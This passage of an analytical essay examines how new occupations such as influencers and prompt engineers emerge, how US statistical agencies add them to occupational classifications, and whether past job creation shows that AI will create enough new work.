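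Buyers may also want one person to do several tasks. An advertiser could hire a writer, a camera operator and an actor separately, but an influencer's followers trust her in particular, so her work is hard to divide. The estate agent's customers mainly want a flat, so the filming remains a sideline.

These conditions can change, and tasks can move back. Typing was once specialised work, before word processors helped turn it into something nearly everyone did for themselves. A forecaster who learns of a new technology can ask about each condition, but some answers depend on decisions that employers and workers have not yet made.

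### AI work in American résumés

The spread of AI tools since 2022 has let researchers watch this process as it happens. In *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis*, Nordfors (2026) asked whether people who work with AI had become a separate occupation. He used 8.2 million American résumés written between August 2022 and January 2026. His employer, BOLD, runs résumé-building websites.

Nordfors defines an occupation as a group of people who share a professional vocabulary and have similar wider skills, with each feature sustaining the other. If removing the shared words from their résumés makes the similarity disappear, the group depended on that vocabulary. His definition doesn't rely on job titles, which often change later than the work does.

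He selected résumés that mentioned any of 34 terms from computing and AI, sampled 15,000 for each half-year, and recorded which of 364 terms each one contained. Because common words often appear together by chance, he shuffled each word among the résumés 200 times and counted a pair as linked only if it appeared together more often than in the shuffled versions. He could then compare the proportion of linked pairs within a group of words with the proportion in the whole vocabulary.

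The AI group contained 22 terms, which make 231 possible pairs. In the second half of 2025, 199 of those pairs were linked, compared with 41 percent of pairs overall, which gives a ratio of

$$\frac{199/231}{0.41} \approx 2.1$$

A ratio of 1 would mean AI terms were no more connected than other technical terms. Nordfors applied the same kind of test to people, checking whether the résumés in a group resembled one another more than other résumés did. The table gives the results for four of the seven groups his software found. DevOps is the work of automating how software gets released and kept running.

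| Group | Ratio for words | Ratio for people (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web development | 2.21 | 1.12 (1.03–1.21) | An occupation |
| AI | 2.09 | 0.94 (0.88–1.00) | Shared words, no cohesive group |
| DevOps | 2.29 | 1.06 (0.94–1.18) | Shared words, unclear for people |
| Business intelligence | 2.00 | 0.97 (0.90–1.03) | Shared words, unclear for people |

Nordfors concludes that AI had acquired a vocabulary by early 2024 but had not become an occupation. People in existing careers had picked up the words. In late 2022, no AI term was linked to any DevOps term, but three years later 53 percent of the possible pairs were linked. "ChatGPT" often appeared beside management jargon such as "spearheaded", while engineers tended to name more specialised tools.

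The finding that AI terms spread into other jobs is convincing, but the finding that no occupation formed is weaker. Of the seven groups, only web development clearly passed the test for people, and five gave unclear results. The test couldn't confirm DevOps as an occupation, so it may also miss a small new one. The AI group included 28 percent of the sampled résumés, or about 4,200, so a few hundred very similar specialists could easily have gone undetected among the managers and programmers who had merely used the tools.

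The timing is also doubtful. The number of linked AI pairs jumped from 39 in December 2023 to 89 in January 2024. Résumé-building sites often suggest phrases to users, so new suggestions could cause a jump like that without any change in people's work.

Nordfors notes that LinkedIn ranked "AI Engineer" as the fastest-growing American job title in 2025. He suggests that an official category with that name might help the people in it to form a group, in which case statisticians would be helping to create the occupation they meant to record.

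### Early signs in job adverts

Job adverts can show what employers want before many people have done the job. Rawat (2026), in *Noise Is Signal*, collected 84,988 English-language adverts from the last quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2024. His software grouped adverts with similar descriptions and recognised a cluster only if it had at least 30 adverts in a quarter, which left 12,347 adverts unclustered. Analysts usually discard these, but Rawat suspected that some of them described occupations that were still too small to count.

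Among the leftovers he found 412 small groups of at least five similar adverts. He scored each group on six features:

- how similar its adverts were to one another;
- how often they asked for unusual skills;
- how far the group differed from existing clusters;
- whether the O\*NET database lacked a matching skill profile;
- how fast the number of adverts was growing;
- whether different job sites listed the same skills for it.

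Of the 412 groups, 87 (21 percent) later became stable clusters. High-scoring groups took an average of 1.4 quarters to do so, and low-scoring ones took 4.1. Growth and agreement between job sites were the most useful features. A standard measure of how isolated a group was from the nearest cluster predicted its future no better than chance. A single unusual advert usually doesn't point to a new occupation, though one may be forming when several employers independently describe the same unusual job.

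Rawat also asked people to judge 120 of the groups. They accepted 77 percent of the groups scoring above 0.75 as coherent new occupations, and these made up 68 percent of all the groups they accepted. If about 21 percent of the 120, or roughly 25, were new occupations, the method would have flagged 22 groups, 17 of them correctly, and missed eight. The 77 percent measures agreement with the judges, not whether the groups later grew into clusters.

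The false alarms had several causes. Some titles came from one employer. For example, a large cloud company posted almost all the adverts for "AI Solutions Architect". Others were fashionable new names for ordinary machine-learning jobs. Adverts for "AI Content Moderator" rose quickly and then collapsed within two quarters. The "AI Tutor" group mixed schoolteaching with work on language models, though its score stayed below the threshold.

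Even the method's successes need careful interpretation. Rawat tested it on three roles that he considers established, and it flagged data engineers, DevOps engineers and specialists in running machine-learning systems two or three quarters before they formed clusters. But companies had been hiring data engineers and DevOps engineers for years before 2022. These jobs "emerged" when his sample contained enough similar adverts, and the sample grew from 8,114 adverts in the first quarter to 15,368 in the last. His final tests also depend on events in late 2024 and early 2025, after the period that the 84,988 adverts cover.

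Nordfors disagrees with Rawat about whether data engineering is an occupation. In the résumés, data engineering terms never formed a separate group and always fell within the wider vocabulary of data analysis, so he calls data engineering a catch-all label. Employers may well advertise a recognisable job that people from many backgrounds can fill, in which case data engineering would look like an occupation in the adverts but not in the résumés.

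Job adverts are also imperfect evidence of what people do in the job. Cox and Corrall warn that employers often don't yet know what they need in a new field, and may write an advert partly to improve their image. In 2023, for example, a company could look up to date by putting "AI" in a job title.

### The prompt engineer

A prompt engineer writes and tests instructions for AI language models. Adverts for the job were already appearing in the last quarter of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In early 2023 the AI company Anthropic advertised for a "Prompt Engineer and Librarian" at up to $335,000 a year, and the Washington Post described the work as the hottest new job in technology. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal called the job obsolete.

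Rawat's data suggest a less dramatic history. "Prompt Engineer" had the highest score of any group in the third quarter of 2024, but it contained only 118 of that quarter's 15,368 adverts, or 0.8 percent, in a sample that drew partly on specialist technology sites. He reports that the group had formed a stable cluster by early 2025, shortly before the Journal dismissed the job. Both verdicts are defensible, because the job existed but was far too small to justify the excitement of 2023.

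A group of 118 adverts is also well above the minimum of 30 for a cluster. Newspapers had been writing about the title for over a year before it topped the ranking, so attentive readers already knew about it when the score picked it out.

In June 2026, Rawat searched O\*NET for "prompt engineer" and got 20 results, none of which described the work. The first was the catch-all category for entertainers and performers, which the US Treasury also matched to influencers. The title's standing in late 2026 is harder to establish, because his job adverts end in 2024 and Nordfors's résumés end in January 2026. The résumés suggest that much of the work had become part of other jobs by January 2026.

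Wilensky's remark about knowledge helps explain why. Many office workers can write an adequate prompt, so the skill is too general to protect. The more technical part is easy to program because language models can write and improve prompts for one another. People who test large AI systems need deeper knowledge, but employers may well give them another title. The title "Agent Systems Engineer", for people who build AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, was growing quickly in Rawat's adverts in 2024.

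Someone who predicted in early 2023 that companies would pay people to write prompts would have been right about the activity, but anyone who retrained expecting hundreds of thousands of such jobs to appear soon may have regretted it.

### Noticing an occupation and predicting one

Rawat's method needs at least five similar adverts in a quarter, so it could find the prompt engineer only after employers had begun to advertise the job. Detecting an occupation after it has started avoids the logical problem that Popper raised, since nobody has to describe an invention before someone makes it, but it gives much less notice than a prediction would. Two or three quarters' warning may help a college plan next year's courses, but it won't help a parent who wonders what job a six-year-old will have in 2046.

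Even detecting influencers as an occupation would have been difficult, because most early ones worked for themselves and did not find work through job adverts. Adverts would more likely have revealed the marketing staff who dealt with bloggers than the bloggers themselves. Rawat similarly warns against applying his findings to informal work, because online job sites mostly list jobs in technology, offices and larger companies.

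Résumés would have helped a little more, because a blogger looking for ordinary work might have mentioned her blog. But Kate, the designer who started blogging when her job left her with spare time, would presumably have described herself as a designer. Someone who made enough money from posting might have had no reason to write a résumé.

Payment records would have been a better source. YouTube had records of whom it paid, and marketing companies kept databases of bloggers for hire, though outsiders could not easily consult either. Answers to government surveys are another possible source, since Gayfield and Laughlin found platform workers by searching them for phrases that suggested such work. But a researcher has to know which phrases to look for, and in 2008 a search for "influencer" would have found very few of the people already doing the job.

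## How statistical offices add an occupation

An influencer who fills in the American Community Survey describes her job in her own words. A coder at the Census Bureau then matches her description to an occupation, and she is counted under that occupation in official figures. In the United States, a new job title can be added to the Census index fairly informally, but a separate occupational code takes years of review.

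### From a survey answer to the index

The coder first looks for the job title in the index. If it isn't there and the coder can't place it, managers judge whether the title describes something distinct and whether enough people are reporting it. If they accept the title, they list it under an existing occupation, and nobody outside the Bureau has to propose it first.

Adding a job title to the index does not make it a separate occupation. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024), a notice inviting proposals for the next SOC revision, gives the example of a "Coronary Care Unit Staff Nurse", whom agencies count as a registered nurse. If the Census Bureau added "influencer" to its index, coders would classify influencers more consistently, but the published tables would still combine them with other workers.

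Influencers are hard to place because they do several kinds of work. Under the SOC's coding guidelines, a worker who fits more than one occupation belongs in the one that requires the most skill, or, if the skill levels are similar, the one that takes most of her time. Of three influencers with equal incomes and audiences, one might spend most of her week editing video, another writing long posts about skincare, and the third performing comedy sketches. If these kinds of work required similar skill, a coder who knew this would count the three as a video editor, a writer and an entertainer, and none of those occupations would grow enough for anyone to notice.

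### What a new code requires

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, makes the final decisions about the SOC. A committee of representatives from 18 federal agencies and components advises it, with BLS in the chair. The committee works from ten principles. Five of them concern managers, supervisors, trainees and healthcare assistants, and the other five affect any proposal for a new occupation:

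- Each occupation belongs in only one detailed category (principle 1).
- The work people do determines their occupation, with skills, education or training considered in some cases (principle 2).
- Workers whose occupation has no category of its own go into an "All Other" category (principle 8).
- The surveys that BLS or the Census Bureau runs must be able to measure the occupation (principle 9).
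- The list should change as little as possible, so that figures from different years remain comparable (principle 10).

Anyone can propose an occupation. OMB asks for a title that fits all the workers, the duties they all perform, the duties only some perform, and an explanation of how the work differs from existing occupations. It also asks for the job titles in use, an indication of how many people do the work, and details of employers, training, licences, tools and professional associations.

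There is no minimum number of workers. OMB explains that surveys may be able to measure a small occupation concentrated in one industry or region but not a larger one spread across the economy. Size still matters, because surveys reach only a sample of workers. Suppose a survey reaches 60,000 workers in an economy of 170 million. An occupation with 100,000 members would supply about

$$60{,}000 \times \frac{100{,}000}{170{,}000{,}000} \approx 35 \text{ respondents}$$

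The estimate would have a margin of error of about a third from sampling alone. If coders also mistook ten of the 35 for public relations specialists, the estimate would fall to about 70,000.

The American Community Survey is much larger and would reach nearly 1,000 members of the same occupation each year, but people describe their work very briefly on it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* that coders usually can't go back to a household to ask what an answer meant, but often can go back to an employer. Employer surveys leave out the self-employed, however, so coders have to recognise an occupation made up mainly of self-employed people from the few words its members write on a household form.

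Inconsistent survey answers would be a serious obstacle to adding influencers as an occupation. Some would write "influencer" or "content creator", but others might write "marketing", "videos" or "self-employed". A proposal could describe the occupation clearly and still fail because statistical offices couldn't identify its members from their answers.

### Requests the committee has judged

For the 2018 SOC, the committee received over 300 comments when it invited them in 2014 and over 6,300 when it did so again in 2016. Its replies to each round, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' two *SOC Responses* documents, show how it applies the principles.

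| Request | Submissions | Committee's response |
|---|---|---|
| Special education teaching assistants | 1 | New code |
| Social media specialists | 1 | No code, but a phrase added to the definition of public relations specialists |
| Mobile developers | 1 | No code, but "Mobile Applications Developer" added as an example of a software developer |
| Professional organisers | 2 | No code, because their duties and skills vary |
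| Education researchers | 537 | No code |
| New title and major group for emergency dispatchers | 4,466 | No change of title or group, but a revised definition |

The request about social media specialists is the closest precedent for influencers. The committee refused it under principle 2, presumably because promoting an organisation on Twitter is still public relations. Instead, it added "May specialize in using social media" to the existing definition. It also refused a separate code for people who install commercial audiovisual systems, partly because the work was the same wherever they did it.

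Influencers have a better case for a separate occupation than social media specialists do, because they promote products to audiences that follow them personally, whereas public relations specialists usually speak for an employer or client. But the committee could reply that influencers are performers who sell advertising, as performers have done for over a century. Anyone proposing the occupation would need to show that, for most influencers, building the audience, making the material and selling the endorsement form one job.

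Several popular examples of new jobs have failed this test, so a job can support many people and still lack its own code. Mobile developers, better known as app developers, did not get a code because the proposer supplied too little information. Professional organisers, whose work resembles that of the "virtual clutter organiser" on Talwar and Hancock's list, failed because coders could already place them in several occupations.

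The committee says that neither the number of comments nor the perceived importance of the workers affects its recommendations. The table supports this, since teaching assistants got a code after one submission and education researchers did not get one after 537. Lobbying can still have some effect at OMB, which used "Public Safety Telecommunicators" as the dispatchers' title in the 2018 SOC against the committee's advice. OMB has since told the committee to review the dispatchers' classification again and to consider a new occupation for care workers, because Congress had raised both issues.

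Acceptance in the first round doesn't guarantee a code either. The committee agreed to add sustainability analysts after the 2014 comments, then dropped them after the second round because their work overlapped with that of environmental scientists and technicians. The 2018 revision took over five years and added a net 27 detailed occupations, bringing the total to 867, compared with 662 in the first SOC in 1977.

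### The 2028 revision

The next SOC is due to take effect in 2028, a year after a revision of the industry classification, so that agencies can adopt the two lists together. OMB invited the first comments from June to August 2024. The American Educational Research Association says it responded by again requesting a code for education researchers.

In September 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported in its *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* that the committee was still reviewing the 2024 comments. The committee had therefore not officially answered any request for a creator code that the comments might contain. The schedule in BLS's *2028 SOC Revision* does not set a date for the second notice, which will contain the committee's initial recommendations. OMB expects to settle the list in 2027, and agencies would begin using it in 2028.

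After 2028, OMB plans to consider revisions only every ten years, so an occupation that missed the August 2024 comment period might have to wait until 2038. If later revisions follow the same timetable, a new occupation will wait between about three and a half and thirteen and a half years for a code to come into use, depending on when in the cycle it becomes distinct enough to propose. The average wait would be eight and a half years, even if the committee accepted every proposal the first time.

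### Where official figures put influencers

In 2023 the Washington Post investigated how federal statistics treat people who earn money on social media. According to *U.S. Still Doesn't Track Social Media as an Industry* (2023), a summary by the accountants' society NYSSCPA, the Post found no mention of such jobs among the 22,607 entries in a Census Bureau list of industries. Tubefilter reported that the Bureau's lists did include pickled onion manufacturing and canary raising.

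Household surveys count people whose main job is making content, but under other names. Some later versions of the story exaggerate the problem. According to Net Influencer's *International Creator Day 2026* (2026), a trade body relied on the Post's article when it said in a report that the census excludes content creators.

Officials have not agreed on which category to use for influencers. The BLS official gave the Post an occupation, "public relations specialists", and an industry, "independent artists, writers and performers". The Treasury later chose the residual category for entertainers. A researcher counting influencers would have to search at least these three groups, all of which consist mostly of people who are not influencers.

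The headline figure in the monthly American jobs report omits most influencers. The report combines a survey of employers with a survey of households. Nguyen (2021) explains in *Are YouTube creators and Twitch streamers included in the monthly jobs report?* that the headline number of jobs gained or lost leaves out the self-employed because it comes from employers' payrolls. If a shop assistant resigns to make videos full-time and the shop doesn't replace him, the payroll figure falls by one, but the household survey still counts him as employed.

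The payroll figure does include some people who make videos for a living, such as Dave Jorgenson, who ran the Washington Post's TikTok account as an employee of the newspaper. The labour economist Eliza Forsythe told Nguyen that most people on these platforms earn nothing, and that those who earn something probably have another main job.

Even with a new code, tables based on people's main jobs would miss anyone who makes videos on the side. Erica Groshen, a former head of BLS, told the Post that many people do a little of this work to get through unemployment or meet unexpected expenses, and that existing estimates may understate its importance. Measuring this side work would require questions about second jobs and occasional earnings as well as a new code.

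Searching what people write on survey forms can fill part of the gap. Gayfield and Laughlin found 490,000 platform workers this way in 2021, but 61.5 percent drove passengers and 13.7 percent worked in food delivery. That leaves about 120,000 people in all other platform work, compared with an estimated 425,000 jobs that year for YouTube alone. The difference doesn't show which number is wrong, because the search used only eight job or employer titles and the YouTube figure counts job equivalents instead of people's main jobs.

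### The Treasury's list

The Treasury's list of tipped occupations appears to be the first federal occupation list to name digital content creators. Congress created a temporary tax deduction for tips in July 2025 and gave the Treasury 90 days to list the occupations whose workers had customarily received tips by the end of 2024. The Treasury published a proposed list that September and the final one in April 2026.

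According to the Internal Revenue Service's *Occupations That Customarily and Regularly Received Tips; Definition of Qualified Tips* (2026), officials compiled the list by looking at the occupations people wrote on their 2023 tax returns and checking who had reported at least $100 in tips. They then grouped the occupations by SOC code. Where a code mixed tipped and untipped workers, or seemed confusing, they split it or combined it with another. This produced a new set of Treasury codes, in which digital content creators are number 209, according to the National Law Review.

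The tax data can't explain why creators are on the list, because only employees' tax forms reported tips separately and most creators work for themselves. Officials also consulted a congressional report, a household survey run by the University of Michigan and records from tip-reporting programmes. Several commenters complained that the proposal did not explain how officials had used these other sources to add occupations. Officials probably listed creators on the judgement that viewers tip them, since there was no official count of how many did.

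The Treasury could act quickly because it had an easier task than the SOC committee. It only had to decide who could claim a deduction, not measure employment in each occupation or keep the figures comparable with earlier years. OMB says it does not consider such uses of the SOC when revising it, so the Treasury's decision gives creators no formal advantage in the 2028 revision.

The deduction also covers little of what influencers earn. A tip must be voluntary, and the person paying must decide the amount without negotiation. Payments that give a follower access to content don't count, and neither does money that the platform keeps. For the hypothetical fashion creator with $44,000 in revenue, only the $3,000 from subscriptions could qualify, and if subscribers are paying for access to her content, she can deduct nothing. A streamer whose viewers send him money after watching for free could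 deduct much more, up to $25,000 a year.

### China, Brazil and Britain

China recognised this kind of work earlier. In July 2020 its labour ministry added "internet marketer" to the national list of occupations. The occupation covers people who promote companies' products on digital platforms, and livestream sellers are included as one type. The ministry added online streamers as a separate occupation in July 2024.

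The ministry announces new occupations in batches between full revisions of its list. The list also has a different purpose from the SOC. Once an occupation is on it, the authorities can set skill standards and organise training and certificates. A government that wants to train livestream sellers therefore has a reason to recognise them before it can count them accurately.

Brazil's official list of occupations also includes digital influencers. The international list, which many countries adapt for their own statistics, has no separate group for them. It dates from 2008, when YouTube had been paying users for about a year.

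In April 2026 Britain's Office for National Statistics published a new version of its industry classification with wording about creators in the explanatory notes, according to Hello Partner's *The Department for Culture, Media and Sport moves to recognise creator businesses* (2026). A parliamentary group on digital creators had proposed the wording. Hello Partner expects the change to make it easier for creators' businesses to get funding and support.

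An industry classification describes businesses, while an occupational one describes what individuals do. A camera operator who works for a YouTuber is counted in the YouTuber's industry, but their occupation is still camera operator. British statisticians may therefore learn more about the income and employees of creators' companies without finding out how many people work as influencers.

### How long recognition takes

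The delay depends on which event counts as the beginning and which list counts as official. The next table measures the delays for influencers from 2007, when YouTube first paid individual users. Some bloggers had earned money earlier, so the true delays are a little longer.

| Occupation | Early paid work | Official recognition | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane designers | 1910, when the Wrights gave "Inventor, aeroplane" as their occupation | 1950, title in the Census index | 40 years |
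| Solar panel installers | Late 1970s | 2010, SOC code | About 30 years |
| Data scientists | About 2008, when the title came into use | 2018, SOC code | About 10 years |
| Livestream sellers in China | About 2016 | 2020, national list | About 4 years |
| Influencers in the United States | 2007 | 2026, Treasury list | 19 years |
| Influencers in the United States | 2007 | 2028 at the earliest, SOC code | At least 21 years |

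The Office of Management and Budget (2009) announced the revision of the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) that gave solar installers a code. Solar installers were few for most of the preceding 30 years, so an earlier code would have produced unreliable figures. Officials also did not revise the list of occupations between 1980 and 2000.

Data scientists were easier to recognize as an occupation than influencers. Most were employees, so BLS could ask their employers what they did, and companies already used the title widely when the committee was preparing the 2018 SOC. The comparison suggests that how long recognition takes depends on more than an occupation's size and public interest in it. Self-employment and varied job titles probably cause delays too, though a handful of cases is too few to measure their effect.

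Someone checking an old forecast against the SOC would therefore be misled. A 1995 prediction that people would earn a living from online endorsements by 2020 would have been correct, but no federal occupational code existed in 2020 to confirm it. Additions to the Census index should provide earlier evidence, because a title can be added without a new code.

### Why the list changes slowly

The main argument for slow revision is that people use occupational statistics to measure change. Suppose official tables show 300,000 public relations specialists, of whom 60,000 are really influencers. If the agencies give influencers their own code, the recorded number of public relations specialists will fall by 20 percent without anyone changing jobs. A college that didn't notice the new code might close its public relations course because the occupation appeared to be shrinking.

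Agencies can reduce the damage by publishing a table that links the old codes to the new ones, and OMB asks proposers to suggest occupations that fit easily into such a table. The table works well when one code splits neatly in two. Influencers would come from several codes, and nobody knows how many from each, so adding them would change several sets of figures by unknown amounts.

Waiting also helps keep briefly popular jobs off the list. If the committee had accepted every job that got excited newspaper coverage in 2023, the SOC might now contain prompt engineers. Survey designers and coders would have had to learn to separate them from software developers and office workers, while much of the work was becoming part of those jobs. Removing a code later creates a second break in the data series. The committee does remove some codes. In the 2018 revision, it moved mathematical technicians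 into a residual category because the surveys could no longer collect reliable data on them.

But slow revision also causes problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking The Future Of Work by Updating Federal Job Classifications* argues that outdated codes make it harder to plan training and hiring, especially in new technology and energy jobs. The official tables don't show what influencers typically earn or whether their numbers are rising. The available figures come mostly from studies that platforms or advertisers paid for.

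The delay is even longer for forecasts than for statistics, because BLS can't project employment in an occupation without data on it, and then has to wait a decade to check the projection. If influencers get a code in 2028 and BLS publishes its first ten-year projection for them in 2030, nobody will be able to check it until 2040, 33 years after YouTube first paid its users.

A ten-year cycle may suit stable occupations but seems too slow for work that can grow this fast. Agencies could keep the main codes fixed and publish experimental counts of promising job titles each year, with warnings about their accuracy. The Census Bureau already collects the written answers it would need. The counts would miss people who use unexpected titles, and some of the titles would soon disappear. But the counts would still give forecasters several years of data before the committee had to decide whether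 an occupation deserved a permanent code.

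## Whether past surprises show that AI will create new jobs

Work can exist for years before it appears on any official list. Similarly, people who expect AI to create plenty of jobs say those jobs will come even though nobody can list them yet, and they often give social media influencers as an example.

Stephen McBride gives the fullest version of this argument in the Rational Optimist Society's *Why AI is not a job killer*. He writes that "Instagram influencer" would have sounded like "an alien language" to someone in 1990, and that fears about AI rest on our inability to imagine jobs that don't exist yet. An essay on the economics site Econlib lists the influencer, the app developer and the cloud architect among the jobs that followed the spread of the internet. George (2026), in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, expects "jobs we haven't even conceived of yet". He works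 at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In Collective[i]'s *The jobs nobody has heard of yet*, a founder of LinkShare, an affiliate marketing business launched in 1996, says forecasts never include the jobs that define an era.

The argument has four premises:

1. Past observers could not name the jobs that were coming.
2. Enough jobs came anyway.
3. So our failure to name future jobs is no evidence that they won't come.
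4. The process that produced new jobs in the past will continue with AI.

If all four hold, AI will create enough new jobs.

Premise 1 is right about the names of new jobs but exaggerated about the activities, since Goldhaber described much of what influencers do. Premise 2 is right about total employment over the past two centuries, but "enough" new jobs can still leave displaced workers worse off. When AT&T installed mechanical telephone switching in American cities between 1920 and 1940, local operator jobs fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade, according to Autor and colleagues. Other people may have taken the jobs that appeared later. The new jobs may also be worse, a doubt that *Will New Jobs Replace Those AI Wipes Out?* raises about influencers.

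### What ignorance can establish

Premise 3 is correct and useful. Someone in 1985 who couldn't think what work typists would do next, and concluded that they would have none, was reasoning badly.

But the same ignorance is no evidence of plenty either. Suppose people would fail to name the coming jobs 95 percent of the time if jobs were going to be plentiful, and 99 percent of the time if they were going to be scarce. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely, and then notices that nobody can name the jobs, should put the chance of plenty at

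$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.5} \approx 49\%$$

A pessimist who started at 20 percent would end at 19. The failure to name future jobs barely changes either estimate, so the optimists' confidence has to come from premise 4.

George and McBride both put the burden of proof on people who expect AI to be different. That is a fair starting point because the historical record is evidence, but the record is short. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of extrapolating from a few cases, gives $(s+1)/(n+2)$ as the chance of another success after $s$ successes in $n$ trials. If we count steam, electricity, the petrol engine and the computer as four successes, the chance that AI will be a fifth is 5/6, or 83 percent. This assumes that AI is the same kind of case as the other four.

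A commentary from the R Street Institute adds a list of failed predictions of job losses. In 2016, for example, the AI expert Ethan Mollick bet that robots would take half of American warehouse jobs within ten years and cut employment to 450,000. Warehouse employment is now about 1.8 million. The same year, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but radiologists are still in great demand.

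Past forecasting failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a date for the end of an occupation, but they don't show that new work will always appear. If nobody can foresee which jobs people will invent, it is also hard to foresee what machines will be able to do, and some of those surprises could be bad for workers.

The World Economic Forum article is more careful than most on this point. Its prediction that unimaginable jobs will arrive depends on the condition "if the patterns of the last 200 years continue", and it also says that AI is different because it will primarily replace jobs.

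### Where new work has come from

McBride's article cites cash machines. The average American bank branch needed 21 tellers before cash machines and 13 afterwards, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more. Banks would have needed 62 percent more branches to keep the total number of tellers the same, and the article reports that teller jobs more than doubled over 40 years.

The number of American bank tellers has fallen since about 2010, as customers have moved to banking on their phones. Cash machines had taken over one of the teller's tasks and made the others more valuable, but phone banking then took over many of those as well.

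The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer a general account of both outcomes that treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call displacement. New tasks in which people have an advantage bring work back, which they call reinstatement. Automation also makes goods cheaper, so people buy more, which raises demand for the tasks that workers still do.

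In a hypothetical economy, 100 tasks each receive an equal share of spending, and people do 60 of them. Machines then take over 10 of those 60, and 20 new tasks appear.

| | Tasks people do | All tasks | Wages as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| People do the new tasks | 70 | 120 | 58% |
| Machines do the new tasks | 50 | 120 | 42% |

The economy gains 20 new kinds of work in both of the last two rows, but only one row has new jobs, because machines do the new tasks in the other. In that case, wages would fall from 60 to 42 percent of output, but total wages would still rise if output grew by more than 44 percent.

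An employer will give a new task to a person if the person is cheaper or if customers prefer one. In symbols, the condition is

$$\frac{w}{a_H} < \frac{r}{a_M} + p$$

where $w$ is the hourly wage, $r$ is the hourly cost of the machine, $a_H$ and $a_M$ are what the person and the machine produce in an hour, and $p$ is what customers will pay extra for a person's work. If a worker costs $30 an hour and finishes two units, each unit costs $15. If a machine makes one for $4, the worker gets the job only if customers will pay at least $11 more for human work, or if the wage falls below $8.

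In the past, people usually did new tasks at first because somebody had to design or program a machine for each one, which could take decades. The main way AI could change this pattern is by removing that delay, since a general system may be able to learn a new task about as soon as people do.

AI has moved some way towards that. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared AI systems to top competitive programmers and to experts with doctorates (Fore, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI can rival someone with a PhD*). As of December 2026, the best systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they have solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for over a century.

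The economist Benjamin Shiller thinks new and unusual work will still be fairly safe from AI. He told Fortune (2026) that AI models need huge amounts of training data, while people learn from much less, so AI probably won't displace someone in a niche with little data. New occupations start out as such niches. But AI companies can pay experts to produce the missing data, as they already do on a large scale. A new occupation might then be safe only until someone finds it worthwhile to collect examples of it.

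### The comparison with horses

The economist Daniel Susskind argues that machines may keep taking over tasks until little work is left for people. Autor and colleagues call this "asymptotic task encroachment" and accept that it is possible under the task model. Labour's share of income would then fall towards zero.

George and McBride dismiss such worries as the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Susskind's objection doesn't depend on that belief, because the amount of work can grow without limit while machines do all the additional work.

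In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to farm horses, which tractors first made less important and then replaced. A reader of the Econlib essay says the number of American horses and mules fell from a peak of 27.5 million to about 3 million.

Railways increased the demand for horses instead of replacing them, because goods still had to be carried to and from the station. An optimist in 1900 could have pointed out that horses had survived canals, steam engines and railways, and that every prediction of their decline had been wrong. Petrol engines then replaced horses on short journeys too.

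Altman's reason for optimism, that people will keep wanting new things, doesn't show that they will need human workers to provide them. Futurism's *Altman Reality* quotes him as "so willing to bet on human drives being what they are", and he expects future jobs to look "sillier and sillier" to us. He is probably right about what people will want, but demand for transport also grew after 1915 while the use of horses to provide it declined.

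Unlike horses, people can retrain, own shares in the companies that automate their work, and vote, so a fall in the value of their work need not make them poor. But this doesn't show that they will have jobs, which is what the optimists promised.

### What could keep people in work

One common reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that Herbert Simon used in 1960. Another Econlib reader gives the example of one worker who can make 6 shirts or 3 hammers in a day and another who can make 24 shirts or 5 hammers. The slower worker gives up 2 shirts for each hammer and the faster one gives up 4.8, so both gain if the slower worker makes hammers and sells them for, say, 3 shirts each.

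The principle holds even if the faster worker is a robot, but it guarantees only that some trade is worthwhile, not that it pays enough to live on. It also depends on the robot's time being scarce. If a second robot costs less than the slower worker needs to live on, the owner will buy the robot instead of hiring the worker.

So a lot depends on the cost of computing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if AI could do all valuable work and computing power kept growing. He calls such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI) and defines it by what it can do in the economy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise this approach for making the question precise.

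Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include crafts, literature and hospitality, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. He shows that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, and that some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

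In the simplest case, where machines can be found in every kind of work, total output is

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the amount of computing power, $A$ is the output that one unit of it produces, $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, and $c_s$ is the computing power needed to replace one of them. A worker's wage is $A c_s$, the value of the computing power they save. The wage is lower in work that stays entirely human, because otherwise someone would automate it.

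Suppose replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes ten units of computing power at $2 each. Accountants can then find work only by charging less than $20 an hour. If better software cuts the requirement to four units, that limit falls to $8.

Restrepo finds that people can still work after AGI, and that their average wage is higher than before. But wages stop rising as the economy grows. If human work is equivalent to 500 units of computing power, workers receive half of all income when machines supply another 500 units, and 1 percent when machines supply 49,500. There could be jobs for everyone, including many new ones, while almost all income went to the owners of computers.

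The limit on computing may protect workers for some time. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about $10^{21}$ operations a second and that one human brain performs at least $10^{16}$, which would give eight billion brains 80,000 times the computers' capacity. I don't take much comfort from this, because a machine doesn't have to imitate a whole brain to do somebody's job. Pocket calculators have a tiny fraction of a brain's capacity, yet they replaced a good deal of mental arithmetic.

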